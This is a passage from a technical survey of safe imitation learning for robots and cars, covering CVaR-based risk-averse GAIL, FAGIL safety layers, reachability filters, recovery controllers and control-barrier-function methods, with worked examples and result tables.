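where Z is the total cost of an episode and α is 0.9 for the worst tenth. For the uneven policy, setting ν to 1 gives 1 + (0.1 × 90)/0.1 = 91. Episodes that cost less than ν contribute nothing to the second term, so reducing CVaR means changing the policy in ways that make the most expensive episodes cheaper or rarer.

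In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) add this quantity to GAIL's objective with a fixed weight and call the result risk-averse imitation learning. They did this because, on several simulated tasks, trained GAIL policies had more very bad episodes than the expert, even where their typical episode was good. The table gives the average return over the worst tenth of 50 test episodes (higher is better).

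| Task | Expert | GAIL | Risk-averse imitation learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

The new term improved the worst episodes on all five tasks, and the average return during training rose about as quickly as with GAIL. However, the worst tenth of 50 episodes is only five, so one early fall can change their average a lot. That may be why the expert did worse than the risk-averse policy on Hopper and worse than both learned policies on Walker.

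Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, could not reproduce GAIL's poor tail results, although they used the same implementation. They did not find this surprising, because the simulated tasks are deterministic and the only randomness comes from the policy. They also report correcting an apparent error in one of the published gradient formulas before running risk-averse imitation learning.

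Their main objection to risk-averse imitation learning is that it adjusts the learner's side of the objective for risk but still compares it with the expert's average behaviour. An expert who takes a calculated risk therefore looks the same as one who never does. Risk-sensitive GAIL adjusts both sides. It aims to minimise expected cost while keeping the learner's CVaR no higher than the expert's. Since the true cost is unknown, the discriminator searches for a cost function under which the learner's mixture of mean and CVaR most exceeds the expert's.

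Lacotte and colleagues also prove that closely matching the expert's average behaviour does not ensure a close match in the worst episodes. If the distance between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures is at most δ, the gap in CVaR over the worst fraction p of episodes can still be as large as δ/p, which is 10δ for the worst tenth. A small difference from the expert can be spread over all episodes or concentrated in the few worst ones, and GAIL's objective does not distinguish between the two.

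They added noise to make the tasks uncertain. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, one of the two pushes had a random strength 20% of the time. They added similar noise to the torque on a pendulum. For Hopper and Walker, they added noise to the costs, so the extra risk was in the scoring rather than the robot's movement. The table shows the average return over the worst 30% of episodes, with 95% confidence intervals over ten runs.

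| Task | Expert | GAIL | Risk-averse imitation learning | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 294 | 109 ± 36 | 163 ± 19 | 208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | −401 | −1,495 ± 46 | −1,527 ± 56 | −1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper | 5,590 | 4,913 ± 231 | 5,141 ± 215 | 5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | 6,440 | 5,341 ± 352 | 6,012 ± 215 | 6,111 ± 202 |

Risk-sensitive GAIL has the best average on every task, but its interval overlaps with that of risk-averse imitation learning on all but CartPole. The differences become clearer when Lacotte and colleagues average only the ten best of the last 100 policies from each run. Choosing those ten requires testing all 100, and on a physical robot the bad ones would cause damage during the tests.

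### The tail of which cost?

Both papers evaluate policies by the simulator's task return, so none of these figures measures safety directly. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, a very low return often indicates an early fall, because a fall ends the episode. HalfCheetah episodes have a fixed length, so a low return there may only mean that the robot ran slowly.

During training, neither method has access to even that return. The total Z used in risk-averse imitation learning comes from the discriminator, so its worst episodes are the ones that look least like the expert's. On the demonstrated path, where D is 0.5, the wheeled robot receives 0.69 per step. A harmless detour of 40 steps with D at 0 loses about 28 units, while knocking a crate over in a single step and then returning to the path loses 0.69. The detour is far more likely to fall in the worst tenth of episodes, and the CVaR term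 will then discourage it most strongly. If the collision instead ended the episode at step 10 of 100, it would lose about 62 units and rank as worse than the detour. The termination rule therefore again determines whether the tail contains the dangerous episodes.

Risk-sensitive GAIL partly addresses this problem. Its objective covers every cost function the discriminator can represent, so if the true safety cost is among them and training succeeds completely, the learner's tail risk on that cost will be no worse than the expert's. This holds only at the solution. During training, the policy responds to the discriminator's current cost function, which may have little to do with collisions.

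A designer with a bumper sensor could make the tail relevant to safety by applying CVaR to the collisions themselves, for instance requiring that the worst tenth of episodes average no more than five unsafe steps. Neither paper tests this, and the algorithm would still have to observe rare accidents to reduce them. If the robot has a serious crash in one episode in 1,000, about 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no such crash, and the CVaR estimates from those batches don't reflect the danger.

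Training on the tail also requires more data, because most episodes fall outside it. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 expert demonstrations and collected 100 episodes per iteration. They trained the main version of their method with ordinary GAIL for the first 100 iterations to keep it from getting stuck in a poor solution. The risk term therefore has no effect during the first 10,000 episodes, when the policy is least trained. Santara and colleagues acknowledge that their learner, too, has to act in the real world during training, and they suggest moving that stage to a simulator.

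## Restricting actions: safety layers during training and after it

Penalties and budgets discourage dangerous actions, but the policy can still take them. A safety layer sits between the policy and the motors and replaces dangerous actions with safe ones. On the ten-step ledge, where an untrained policy nearly always fell, a layer that blocked the one fatal action would prevent every fall, because it works before either network has learned anything. To build such a layer, the designer must already know where the edge is and how the robot moves.

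A list of forbidden actions is rarely enough, because robots have momentum. Suppose the wheeled robot is 1.05 metres from a crate and moving at 1 m/s. Its brakes slow it by at most 0.5 m/s², so it needs a full metre to stop. If it holds its speed for another tenth of a second, it will be 0.95 metres from the crate and unable to stop in time. A safety layer that checked only whether the next position was collision-free would allow that action.

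### Checking an action against the worst case

Geiger and Straehle, in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, built a layer that looks further ahead and trained it together with GAIL. Their method, FAGIL, treats an action as safe only if the vehicle can still avoid every collision afterwards, whatever the other road users do. Let q(s) be minus the distance to the nearest obstacle, so that it is negative when the vehicle is clear and positive when it overlaps something. The layer then needs

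W(s,a) = min over own continuations, max over others' behaviour, max over future times, of q,

and an action is safe if W is at most zero. The last maximum picks out the worst moment instead of adding up all of them, so a long stretch of careful driving can't compensate for one collision.

FAGIL cannot search every possible continuation of an action, so it tries a few fallback manoeuvres, such as an emergency brake and a swerve. For each other vehicle, it computes the rectangle that the vehicle could reach at its maximum speed and acceleration, and a fallback must stay outside all of these rectangles. The action is safe if at least one fallback works. Otherwise the safety layer rejects it, even though an untried manoeuvre might have succeeded.

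If the robot brakes at once, W is −0.05 because it stops 5 centimetres short of the crate. If it holds its speed for a tenth of a second and then brakes, it would run 5 centimetres into the crate, so W is +0.05 and the layer rejects the action.

### From single checks to a set of safe actions

Each check covers one action, but a policy with continuous actions can choose from infinitely many. FAGIL extends each check to nearby actions using Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast W can change as the action changes. In the crate example, each extra 1 m/s² of acceleration during the next tenth of a second raises W by at most about 0.22. Full braking, at −0.5 m/s², has a W of −0.05, so every acceleration within 0.05/0.22 ≈ 0.23 m/s² of it must also be safe. One check therefore clears every acceleration from −0.5 to −0.27 m/s². The true limit is about −0.25 m/s², so the method excludes a few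 safe actions but never admits an unsafe one.

FAGIL applies this to a grid that divides the possible actions into boxes. It checks the centre of each box and accepts the box if the centre's safe neighbourhood covers all of it. With ten boxes, each 0.1 wide, between −0.5 and 0.5, it accepts only the two with the hardest braking. It rejects the box from −0.3 to −0.2 because part of that box is unsafe.

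The method depends on a tight bound on how fast W can change. Geiger and Straehle prove a general bound, α·max(1, β^T), where α limits how fast q changes with the state, β limits how much one time step can magnify a small difference, and T is the number of steps. If α is 1 and β is 1.1, the bound is 6.7 for 20 steps and 117 for 50. With a bound of 117, the check on full braking would certify a neighbourhood extending only 0.0004 on either side, and no box would pass. Checking safety over many steps therefore requires a tighter bound for the particular vehicle.

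A second version, FAGIL-E, checks the corners of each box instead of its centre. If W is a convex function of the action, its largest value over a box lies at a corner, so safe corners imply a safe box. The proof requires linear dynamics, a convex q and fallbacks planned in advance as fixed sequences of actions. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that their driving experiment meets these conditions only roughly, so only the centre-checking version, FAGIL-L, has the strict guarantee there.

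### Replacing an action and keeping track of its probability

If the policy's action lies in a safe box, the robot executes it unchanged. If it lies in an unsafe box, the layer shifts it to the corresponding point in the nearest safe box, rescaling it if the boxes differ in size.

This particular replacement keeps adversarial training possible. The policy update needs the probability density of the action that the robot executed, and so does the entropy term. Sending every unsafe proposal to a single safe action, such as full braking, would put a lump of probability on one point, where no density exists. Squeezing the whole range of actions into the safe region would preserve a density, but it would also move proposals that were already safe. Shifting boxes avoids both problems. Several proposals can now lead to the same executed action ā, so FAGIL adds up their densities with the change-of-variables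 formula:

p(ā) = Σ_k |det J_k(ā)| · p̂(g_k⁻¹(ā)).

Here p̂ is the density of the policy's proposals, g_k is the map that moves box k, and the sum covers every box whose image contains ā. The determinant of J_k, the derivative of the inverse map, corrects for stretching or shrinking. It is 1 for a pure shift and 2 if the map halves the length of a one-dimensional box.

Suppose the untrained policy near the crate chooses uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, with a density of 1 everywhere. The layer moves all eight unsafe boxes onto the box from −0.4 to −0.3. The density there becomes 9, which is 1 from the box itself plus 1 from each of the eight boxes moved onto it. The density stays at 1 in the hardest-braking box, from −0.5 to −0.4, so the total probability is still 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. An algorithm that ignored the layer would use a density of 1 where the correct value is 9.

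The map's discontinuity at the edges of boxes is a drawback for training, because two nearly identical proposals on either side of an edge can lead to quite different manoeuvres.

Sometimes no whole box is safe even though some single action is. FAGIL therefore stores the last fallback that passed the check. If the next check finds no safe box, the vehicle carries out the next step of the stored fallback and keeps the remaining steps for later. By induction, a vehicle that starts with a safe action has one at every later step, so it stays safe for the whole horizon. This guarantee applies to every episode the layer controls, including the first episodes of training, provided the model of the vehicle and its surroundings is correct.

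### Why the layer belongs in training

Training the policy without the layer and adding it afterwards would take much less computation. The deployed vehicle would be just as safe, but training would not have exposed the policy to the layer's changes to its actions.

Geiger and Straehle illustrate the consequence of adding the safety layer only at test time with a car following another on a highway. The expert always keeps a constant speed and distance. A policy trained without the layer occasionally accelerates by mistake and starts closing on the car in front. The car's momentum then carries it into an unsafe state, from which the policy has learned to drop back to the expert's speed and distance. At test time, the layer blocks the step into the unsafe state, and the only safe action left is to pull onto the side strip. The policy never visited the side strip in training, so it has not learned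 how to return and stays there for the rest of the episode.

If the mistake happens once in a thousand steps, the unprotected policy spends about 0.2 steps of a 100-step episode away from state 1, half of that time in the unsafe state. With the layer added at test time, the car never enters the unsafe state, but it spends 4.9 steps away from state 1. The cloned policy described earlier, which never recovers from its first error, has the same loss, and in both cases the loss grows roughly quadratically with episode length for the same reason. A layer that is active during training would put the car on the side strip while the policy can still learn. The discriminator would score the parked car as unlike the expert, and the policy could learn to drive back or to avoid the mistake.

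The general result compares total costs under the expert's true cost function c*, which the learner doesn't know. Let ε be the total variation distance between the learner's and the expert's time-averaged occupancy measures, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a policy trained with the layer reaches distance ε, its total cost over T steps differs from the expert's by at most

2εT‖c*‖,

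where ‖c*‖ is the largest cost of a single step. If a policy reaches distance ε without the layer and someone then adds it, there are environments in which the difference is at least a fixed constant times

min(εT², T)·‖c*‖.

The cap is T because an episode of T steps cannot incur more than T steps' worth of cost. Another upper limit is 4εT²‖c*‖/ν, where ν is the smallest share of time that the expert spends in any state it visits. This limit is 100 times looser for an expert that spends only 1% of its time in some state than for one that stays in a single state.

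These bounds measure how well the policy imitates the expert, not how safe it is. The first also assumes that training with the layer has reduced ε, which may be harder than without it. The proofs assume that the expert never takes an action the layer would change. Human drivers often follow the car ahead more closely than a worst-case analysis allows, and then a policy restricted by the layer cannot match them exactly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is little help in that case, because it is at its maximum for any two behaviours that never overlap, whether they are ten centimetres or ten metres apart. Geiger and Straehle therefore draw on Wasserstein GAIL, a variant that accounts for the size of the gap.

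### The highway experiment

The FAGIL experiments used highD, a set of car trajectories that drones recorded over German highways. The data came from one section of road and included about 1,500 trajectories of roughly 20 seconds each, 300 of which were kept for testing. The policy controlled one car's acceleration along and across the road, while the other cars repeated their recorded movements. Each method was tested with a Gaussian policy and with a normalizing flow, a network that can represent more complicated distributions of actions. The displacement columns show the average and final distances between the learned and recorded paths over four seconds.

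| Policy | Method | Average displacement | Final displacement | Probability of crash or leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | GAIL | 0.47 | 1.32 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian | Reward-augmented imitation learning | 0.48 | 1.35 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian | GAIL, layer at test time only | 0.60 | 1.78 | 0.00 |
| Gaussian | FAGIL-L | 0.60 | 1.77 | 0.00 |
| Gaussian | FAGIL-E | 0.59 | 1.70 | 0.00 |
| Flow | GAIL | 0.44 | 1.22 | 0.11 |
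| Flow | Reward-augmented imitation learning | 0.53 | 1.50 | 0.11 |
| Flow | GAIL, layer at test time only | 0.59 | 1.72 | 0.00 |
| Flow | FAGIL-L | 0.57 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Flow | FAGIL-E | 0.58 | 1.69 | 0.00 |

The safety layer eliminated the crashes and increased the average displacement by about 25 to 32%. Penalising collisions in the reward didn't reduce them here, and with the Gaussian policy, the penalised version crashed more often than plain GAIL. Geiger and Straehle suggest that the small data set may partly explain this.

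The zeros for FAGIL-L confirm a proof that covers this simulator. FAGIL-E's proof does not quite apply here, so its zeros are only evidence from at most 300 test trajectories.

Adding the layer only at test time worked almost as well as training with it. The differences in average displacement are 0.02 or less, so the experiment gives little evidence that the quadratic growth matters in practice. That may be because the displacements cover only four seconds, which leaves little time for errors to build up. A designer who trains in a simulator and needs only the finished policy to be safe could reasonably save computation by adding the layer at the end. On a physical robot, there is reason to train with the layer regardless of the theorem, because the robot would otherwise crash while learning. However, the published crash rates were measured on the test set, not during training.

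Several features of the experiment made safety easier to guarantee. The simulator used the same simple equations of motion as the safety layer, so the layer's model was exact. FAGIL can account for uncertainty about the vehicle, such as a slippery road, by treating it as another adversary in the worst-case calculation, but this shrinks the set of safe actions. The researchers removed starting states that were already unsafe. They also ignored vehicles behind the car, on the grounds that it isn't to blame if another driver rear-ends it, and because most starting states would have counted as unsafe if the drivers behind it were adversarial. The recorded cars could not react to the learner, so the test did not show how they would respond to its more cautious driving.

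The grid also makes the method hard to scale. Dividing each of the two accelerations into ten gives 100 boxes, but doing the same for a robot arm with seven joints would give ten million. Even with 100 boxes, computing one safe set took about 1.5 seconds on a standard processor. At that speed, computing safe sets for a million training steps would take more than 17 days. That speed is also 30 times too slow for a robot that makes twenty decisions a second. Geiger and Straehle expect parallel code to reduce the computation time substantially.

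### Predicting collisions instead of ruling them out

A safety layer can be faster and less cautious if it predicts what other vehicles will probably do instead of allowing for the worst. *SHAIL* (Jamgochian, Buehrle and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach to driving through a roundabout. It is also an adversarial method with a safety layer that is active during training. The policy chooses from a fixed set of manoeuvres, each aiming for a certain speed at a certain time. The layer multiplies the policy's preference for each manoeuvre by the predicted probability that it is safe, then rescales the results to add up to one.

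If the policy assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to accelerating, holding speed and braking hard, and the predictor predicts that accelerating will cause a collision, the probabilities become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The algorithm stores the safety predictions with each choice so that the later policy update uses the correct probability for holding speed, 0.75 instead of 0.3. It also uses the predictor to stop a manoeuvre that becomes unsafe halfway through.

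In the experiments, the predictor checked whether the car would hit another vehicle if the other vehicles kept their current velocity. The car followed its recorded path and controlled only its acceleration. The table shows the percentage of test episodes without a collision. For the learned policies, this is an average over five training runs.

| Method | Vehicles from the training recording | New vehicles, same roundabout |
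|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 45.3 | 40.4 |
| Rule-based driver model | 66.2 | 56.3 |
| GAIL | 68.3 | 51.6 |
| Menu of manoeuvres, no safety layer | 53.0 | 39.9 |
| SHAIL | 77.7 | 64.4 |

SHAIL did best in both tests but still collided in 22% and 36% of episodes. Jamgochian and colleagues describe the layer as a way to guarantee that the car executes only safe and feasible actions, but the guarantee can be no more reliable than the predictor. The predictor assumes constant velocity, which is often wrong in a roundabout because vehicles brake and accelerate all the time. The layer also keeps hard braking available at all times, even when it will not prevent a collision, because the policy must always have an action to choose.

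Without the safety layer, the car drove worse than plain GAIL because the menu meant it had to hold a fixed acceleration even when traffic changed. Even with the layer, its accelerations were jerky and much less like the human drivers' than GAIL's were. All the training took place in a simulator. On a real road, a layer this unreliable would reduce accidents during training but still allow a great many.

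### Filtering a finished policy

Many imitation policies learn entirely from recordings, so they need protection only once they start to act. *RAIL: Reachability-Aided Imitation Learning for Safe Policy Execution* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) adds a safety filter to two such policies, Diffusion Policy and ACT, which plan several actions at a time. Neither policy uses a discriminator, and the filter is not used during training.

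Reachability-aided imitation learning checks each plan in two ways. It first computes a region guaranteed to contain every point the robot will sweep through, including between time steps, and requires this region to be free of obstacles. It then looks for a manoeuvre that would bring the robot safely to a stop from the end of the planned movement. If either check fails, the robot follows the backup manoeuvre from the last plan that passed, much as FAGIL does.

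The filter reduced collisions to zero in every simulated test, but its effect on task performance varied. In a medium-sized maze, the unfiltered Diffusion Policy always reached the goal, but only 15% of its episodes were free of safety violations. With the filter, it reached the goal safely in 97% of episodes. The backup planner alone did so in 58%, because it can avoid walls but cannot plan a long route. The test favored the filter because the recordings included runs that hit the walls, and the policy had not been trained with a rule against hitting them.

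In a harder task, a robot arm had to pick up a can among clutter and place it in a bin. The filter raised safe success from 58% to 68% for Diffusion Policy but lowered it from 62% to 58% for ACT. Both policies still pushed obstacles aside to reach the can, although they had learned from safe demonstrations. The filter repeatedly rejected Diffusion Policy's proposed movements, which nearly doubled the time it took, from 723 steps to 1,385. Among other policies trained with different settings, the change in safe success ranged from a loss of 18 percentage points to a gain of 16. On average, the filter worked better with policies that committed to 8 actions at a time than with those that committed to 16, perhaps because the 8-action policies could respond sooner after an override.

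The filter also ran on a physical arm that moved a bottle past wine glasses, where it took about 0.42 seconds to check each plan. It requires the positions of all the obstacles, which it treated as stationary boxes, and a prediction of what the robot will observe after its next movements. Jung and colleagues expect that prediction to be difficult for policies that act on camera images. Where these requirements are met, the filter could also protect a pretrained policy's first real episodes of adversarial fine-tuning, although they did not test this.

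### Training a policy that needs no filter

FAGIL shows why a policy trained behind a safety layer is usually unsafe without it. In the crate example, the policy proposes accelerating at 0.25 m/s², and the layer changes this to braking at 0.35 m/s². The executed action, the discriminator's score and the reward are the same as if the policy had proposed the braking itself. Training therefore gives the policy no reason to stop proposing the acceleration, and the robot will hit the crate if the layer is removed.

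Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, use a filter to train the policy rather than to override its actions, and the finished policy acts without a filter. Their method is a form of behaviour cloning with DAgger, not adversarial imitation. Each cycle starts with one ordinary training step towards the expert's actions, followed by one or more safety steps. In each safety step, the filter finds the safe action closest to each of the policy's own actions, and the algorithm trains the policy towards it. The number of safety steps per cycle grows slowly, from one to at most eight in the experiments.

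They tested the method on a simulated racing car, with an expert that itself broke the track limits in 26% of episodes.

| Training method | Episodes with a violation | Mean lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Cloning the expert with its actions filtered | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Adding a penalty for unsafe actions, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Interleaved safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 |

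The interleaved method cut violations from 15% to 1% without slowing the car. Copying safe actions wasn't enough to prevent violations, because a clone of the filtered expert still makes small errors near the edge of the track. Results with the penalty were sensitive to its weight, as they generally are in adversarial imitation. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 10 slowed the laps and increased violations to 21%.

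Cao and Borrelli's theory does not explain this result. They prove that, under certain conditions, the policy's actions approach the safe set on the states in the training data. Those conditions did not hold in racing, where the filter corrected only 6 to 7.5% of the states used in the safety steps. The benefit came mostly from the data, because the safety steps changed how the car drove early in training and led it to states where the expert's own advice was safer. An ordinary clone retrained on data from an interleaved run had violations in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 of 360 for a clone retrained on data from an ordinary run.

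None of this makes training itself safe. For the first 90 of the 300 training epochs, nearly every test episode without a filter included a violation, regardless of method. These tests don't count violations during training, when the learner shared control with the expert to collect data, but they show that the policy was not fit to drive alone during those epochs. The proofs cover only the training states, and Cao and Borrelli consider a run-time filter a sensible fallback.

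### How overrides distort the training data

When a filter or a recovery controller takes over, the recorded episode contains actions from two controllers, but the algorithm updates only the policy. Methods such as PPO make each recorded action more likely if good results followed it and less likely if bad ones did. If a recovery controller made the robot reverse away from a crate and the algorithm attributes that action to the policy, the update changes the probability of an action that the policy did not select.

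*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, with legged robots that must learn without falling. A separate recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region around its normal standing posture. The usual correction for data from another controller is importance sampling, which weights each action by the ratio of the learner's probability of choosing it to the other controller's. Many recovery controllers are deterministic, so their actions have no density and the ratio is undefined. When the ratio exists, it can be extremely unstable, because a recovery controller is meant to act differently from the learner. In the paper's measurements, importance sampling increased the variance of the policy update by as much as 13 orders of magnitude.

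Their solution is to leave the recovery actions out of one part of the calculation. The probability of an episode is a product that includes one factor for each action. The recovery controller's factors don't depend on the learner's network weights θ, so they disappear when one takes the derivative of the logarithm. What remains is

∇J = E[(Σ_t m_t · ∇ log π(a_t|s_t)) · R],

where m_t is 1 when the learner is in control and 0 when the recovery controller is, and R is the return of the whole episode. The return still includes the time spent recovering, so a learner that keeps needing rescue gets a lower return and learns to avoid it. The result is an unbiased gradient for the learner and the recovery controller acting together, which suits a robot that keeps the controller after training.

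The full method also imitates the recovery controller's actions, but only from successful recoveries, and it enlarges the safe region as training proceeds. In simulation, it had 255 times fewer training falls than PPO on HalfCheetah, 43 times fewer on Ant and 21 times fewer on Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, with final rewards at least as high. The method starts with a working recovery controller, and these counts exclude any falls that occurred while someone built it.

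The correction's effect is clearest on Ant, where 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall. SafeExplorer reached the required performance in all ten runs, but a version that treated recovery actions as the learner's own reached it in only two. Both versions used the same recovery controller, so accurately recording whether the learner or the recovery controller was acting accounted for much of the difference in what the robot learned.

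In adversarial imitation, a safety layer can also mislead the discriminator. Suppose the operator always turns left before a certain crate, the policy always proposes driving straight on, and the layer changes every proposal into a left turn. If the discriminator receives the executed action, its ideal output is 0.5 and the robot gets a reward of 0.69 per step, as if the policy had learned to turn by itself. If the discriminator receives the proposed action, its ideal output is 0, which pushes the policy towards turning left. But the log then pairs "straight on" with the position the robot reached by turning, and a critic trained on that log will learn that driving straight at the crate is harmless.

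FAGIL uses the executed action and its exact density, which is consistent as long as the safety layer stays in place. When its stored fallback takes over, however, only one action is possible and the policy has no density. Geiger and Straehle expect such steps to be rare and leave a rigorous treatment to later work. The masked gradient should handle them in the policy update, because the discriminator's reward is fixed while each update is calculated. It would not help an AIRL discriminator, whose formula includes the density π(a|s), which does not exist at these steps. Daneshmand and colleagues trained with fixed rewards, so their results do not show whether masking is enough when the reward is learned from episodes that contain overrides.

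## Making the discriminator a barrier function

A safety layer like FAGIL's requires a designer who can describe the danger in advance. Demonstrations contain some of the same information, because a careful operator's path shows where it is safe to drive. Researchers have used demonstrations to learn a control barrier function (CBF). This is a function h(s) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, together with a rule that limits how fast h may fall. One method uses the learned barrier to correct an AIRL policy after training. Another builds the barrier into the discriminator, so the imitation reward discourages the robot from approaching danger too quickly.

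### How a barrier slows an approach

A step from state s to the next state s′ satisfies the barrier condition if

h(s′) − h(s) ≥ −α(h(s)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Barrier functions come from continuous-time control, and Agrawal and Sreenath, in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended them to discrete time for two-legged robots. If α(h) = κh, with κ between 0 and 1, the next value must be at least (1 − κ)·h(s).

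Suppose the wheeled robot can stop instantly, h is its distance to the nearest crate in metres, and κ is 0.1. From one metre away, it may advance 10 centimetres in the first step, 9 in the second and just under 4 in the tenth. After 20 steps it is still at least 12 centimetres away, and it never reaches the crate. With κ at 0.5, it may cover 50 centimetres in the first step and be within a millimetre of the crate after ten. With κ at 1, it may drive up to the crate in one step, and any larger value would let it drive into the crate. The same rule makes the robot recover if it starts in an unsafe state. With κ at 0.1, h has to rise from −1 to at least −0.9 in the next step.

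### What the guarantee requires

A robot that starts with h at zero or above and satisfies the condition at every step will never reach a state where h is negative. This keeps it safe only if h is negative in every unsafe state. The robot also needs a model of its dynamics, to predict s′ before it acts, and at least one action that satisfies the condition.

Momentum can leave a robot with no action that satisfies the condition. In the safety-layer example, the robot is 1.05 metres from a crate and moving at 1 m/s, with brakes that slow it by at most 0.5 m/s². If h is the distance to the crate and κ is 0.1, the robot may advance up to 10.5 centimetres in the next tenth of a second, so it may hold its speed and advance 10. It is then 95 centimetres away and may advance only 9.5 centimetres in the following tenth of a second, but it would travel 9.75 even under full braking. No action now satisfies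 the condition, and the robot will hit the crate.

Distance alone is therefore not a valid barrier for this robot. Subtracting the stopping distance, which is v² metres at a speed of v m/s, fixes this. The first state then has h = 1.05 − 1 = 0.05. Holding speed would lower h to −0.05, which would violate the condition, while full braking would keep h at 0.05.

A controller still has to find the safe action. Agrawal and Sreenath show that this is a nonlinear optimisation problem in discrete time, rather than the quadratic one it is with continuous-time barriers. Random disturbances weaken the guarantee further. If they are unbounded, a large enough one can push any robot out of its safe set, and a barrier can at best make this unlikely. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues study barriers under such disturbances in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier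 Functions*.

### Adding a learned barrier to AIRL

Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022), in *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, train a neural network to represent the barrier function h. Their method, CBFIRL, takes its safe examples from the demonstrations. It also needs examples of danger, but crashing robots to collect them would be unsafe. They therefore use states that the robot must pass through before reaching a dangerous one, such as positions close to an obstacle. If h is negative in these states, a robot constrained by the barrier never reaches the obstacle. In their experiments, a program generated 1,024 of these states by selecting those in which the robot was closer to an obstacle than a set threshold. The designer still decides what counts as dangerous, but by choosing a threshold instead of writing a barrier function.

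The network minimises the barrier loss

Σ_safe max(−h(s), 0) + Σ_near max(h(s), 0),

where the first sum covers the demonstrated states and the second the near-dangerous ones. A demonstrated state with h = −0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss, and one with h = 0.2 adds nothing. An h of zero everywhere would also have a loss of zero, although it would distinguish nothing. Yang and colleagues' heat map shows negative values around the obstacles, so training did avoid this solution in the example they plotted.

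A second loss, the derivative loss, changes the policy. For every state with h ≥ 0 that the policy visits, it adds

max(−(h(s′) − h(s))/Δt − λh(s), 0),

where s′ is the state that the policy's action leads to and Δt is the length of a step. With λ = 1 and steps of a tenth of a second, h may fall from 0.5 to 0.45 without penalty. A fall to 0.4 adds 0.5 to the loss. The algorithm then trains the policy on the AIRL objective plus w times this loss.

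Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racing car and a simulated drone, both of which had to reach a target among moving obstacles. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Task | AIRL collision rate | CBFIRL collision rate | AIRL success | CBFIRL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 8 obstacles | 0.58 (0.07) | 0.49 (0.09) | 0.97 (0.02) | 0.95 (0.03) |
| Car, 16 obstacles | 1.00 (0.12) | 0.80 (0.09) | 0.63 (0.28) | 0.64 (0.07) |
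| Drone, 32 obstacles | 0.61 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.19) | 0.34 (0.37) | 0.30 (0.33) |

CBFIRL collided less often on every task and succeeded about as often. The reduction in collisions is modest for the car, and its size is uncertain for the drone because the results vary so much. The collision rate is probably the number of collisions per episode, since the share of episodes with a collision could not average 1.00 and also vary.

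These results are for finished policies. CBFIRL trains AIRL to convergence before it applies the derivative loss, so the barrier offers no protection during early exploration, when the policy is most dangerous. The barrier function h could instead be ready before the robot's first episode, because the barrier loss needs only the demonstrations and the generated states. But the derivative loss would still be another penalty with a weight to choose, and a random policy would violate the barrier many times before the penalty changed its behaviour. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to the trade-off between safety and reaching the goal, and suggest a shield as a possible remedy.

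### Enforcing the learned barrier

Two years later, much the same group built that shield in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Their method, SECURE, leaves the AIRL policy unchanged and uses the learned barrier to filter its actions. At each step it samples a batch of actions from the policy, predicts where each one leads and discards those that break the barrier condition. It then executes the average of the remaining actions, or the safe action nearest to that average if the average is unsafe.

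| Task | AIRL success | SECURE success | AIRL dangerous cases | SECURE dangerous cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car among 16 moving cars | 46.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 4.2% |
| Simulated arm pushing a top-heavy block | 52.9% | 96.6% | 31.3% | 0% |
| Real arm cutting food near a person | 80% | 90% | 100% | 0% |

The reductions are far larger than CBFIRL's, although the last row is based on only ten episodes per method. The experimenters produced some of the near-dangerous examples for that task by carefully holding their own arms close to the robot.

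Yang and colleagues also tried training the barrier and the policy together on the car task. Dangerous cases occurred 77.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% when they trained the barrier first and then used it as a shield. They explain that a jointly trained policy has to keep adapting to a changing barrier. The same problem could affect adversarial methods, in which the discriminator and the policy always train together.

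Even a barrier trained on good data makes mistakes. On a simple problem with a known correct barrier, the learned one classified 4.1% of unsafe states as safe, although it had trained on correctly labelled states from all over the state space. In another test, Yang and colleagues report strong performance with up to 50% of the labels wrong. But if half of the labels are flipped at random, they carry no information about which states are dangerous, so something other than the labels must explain that result.

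SECURE also requires the robot's dynamics to be known, and Yang and colleagues claim only empirical assurances of safety. A designer who knows the dynamics could run the same shield from the first episode of adversarial training, but Yang and colleagues tested it only on trained policies.

### Replacing the policy with a planner

The barrier-shaped discriminator has its best results with a learner that has no policy network. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the policy with a planner that uses the discriminator's reward directly. The method, MPAIL, learns from the expert's states without the expert's actions, because its discriminator compares pairs of successive states.

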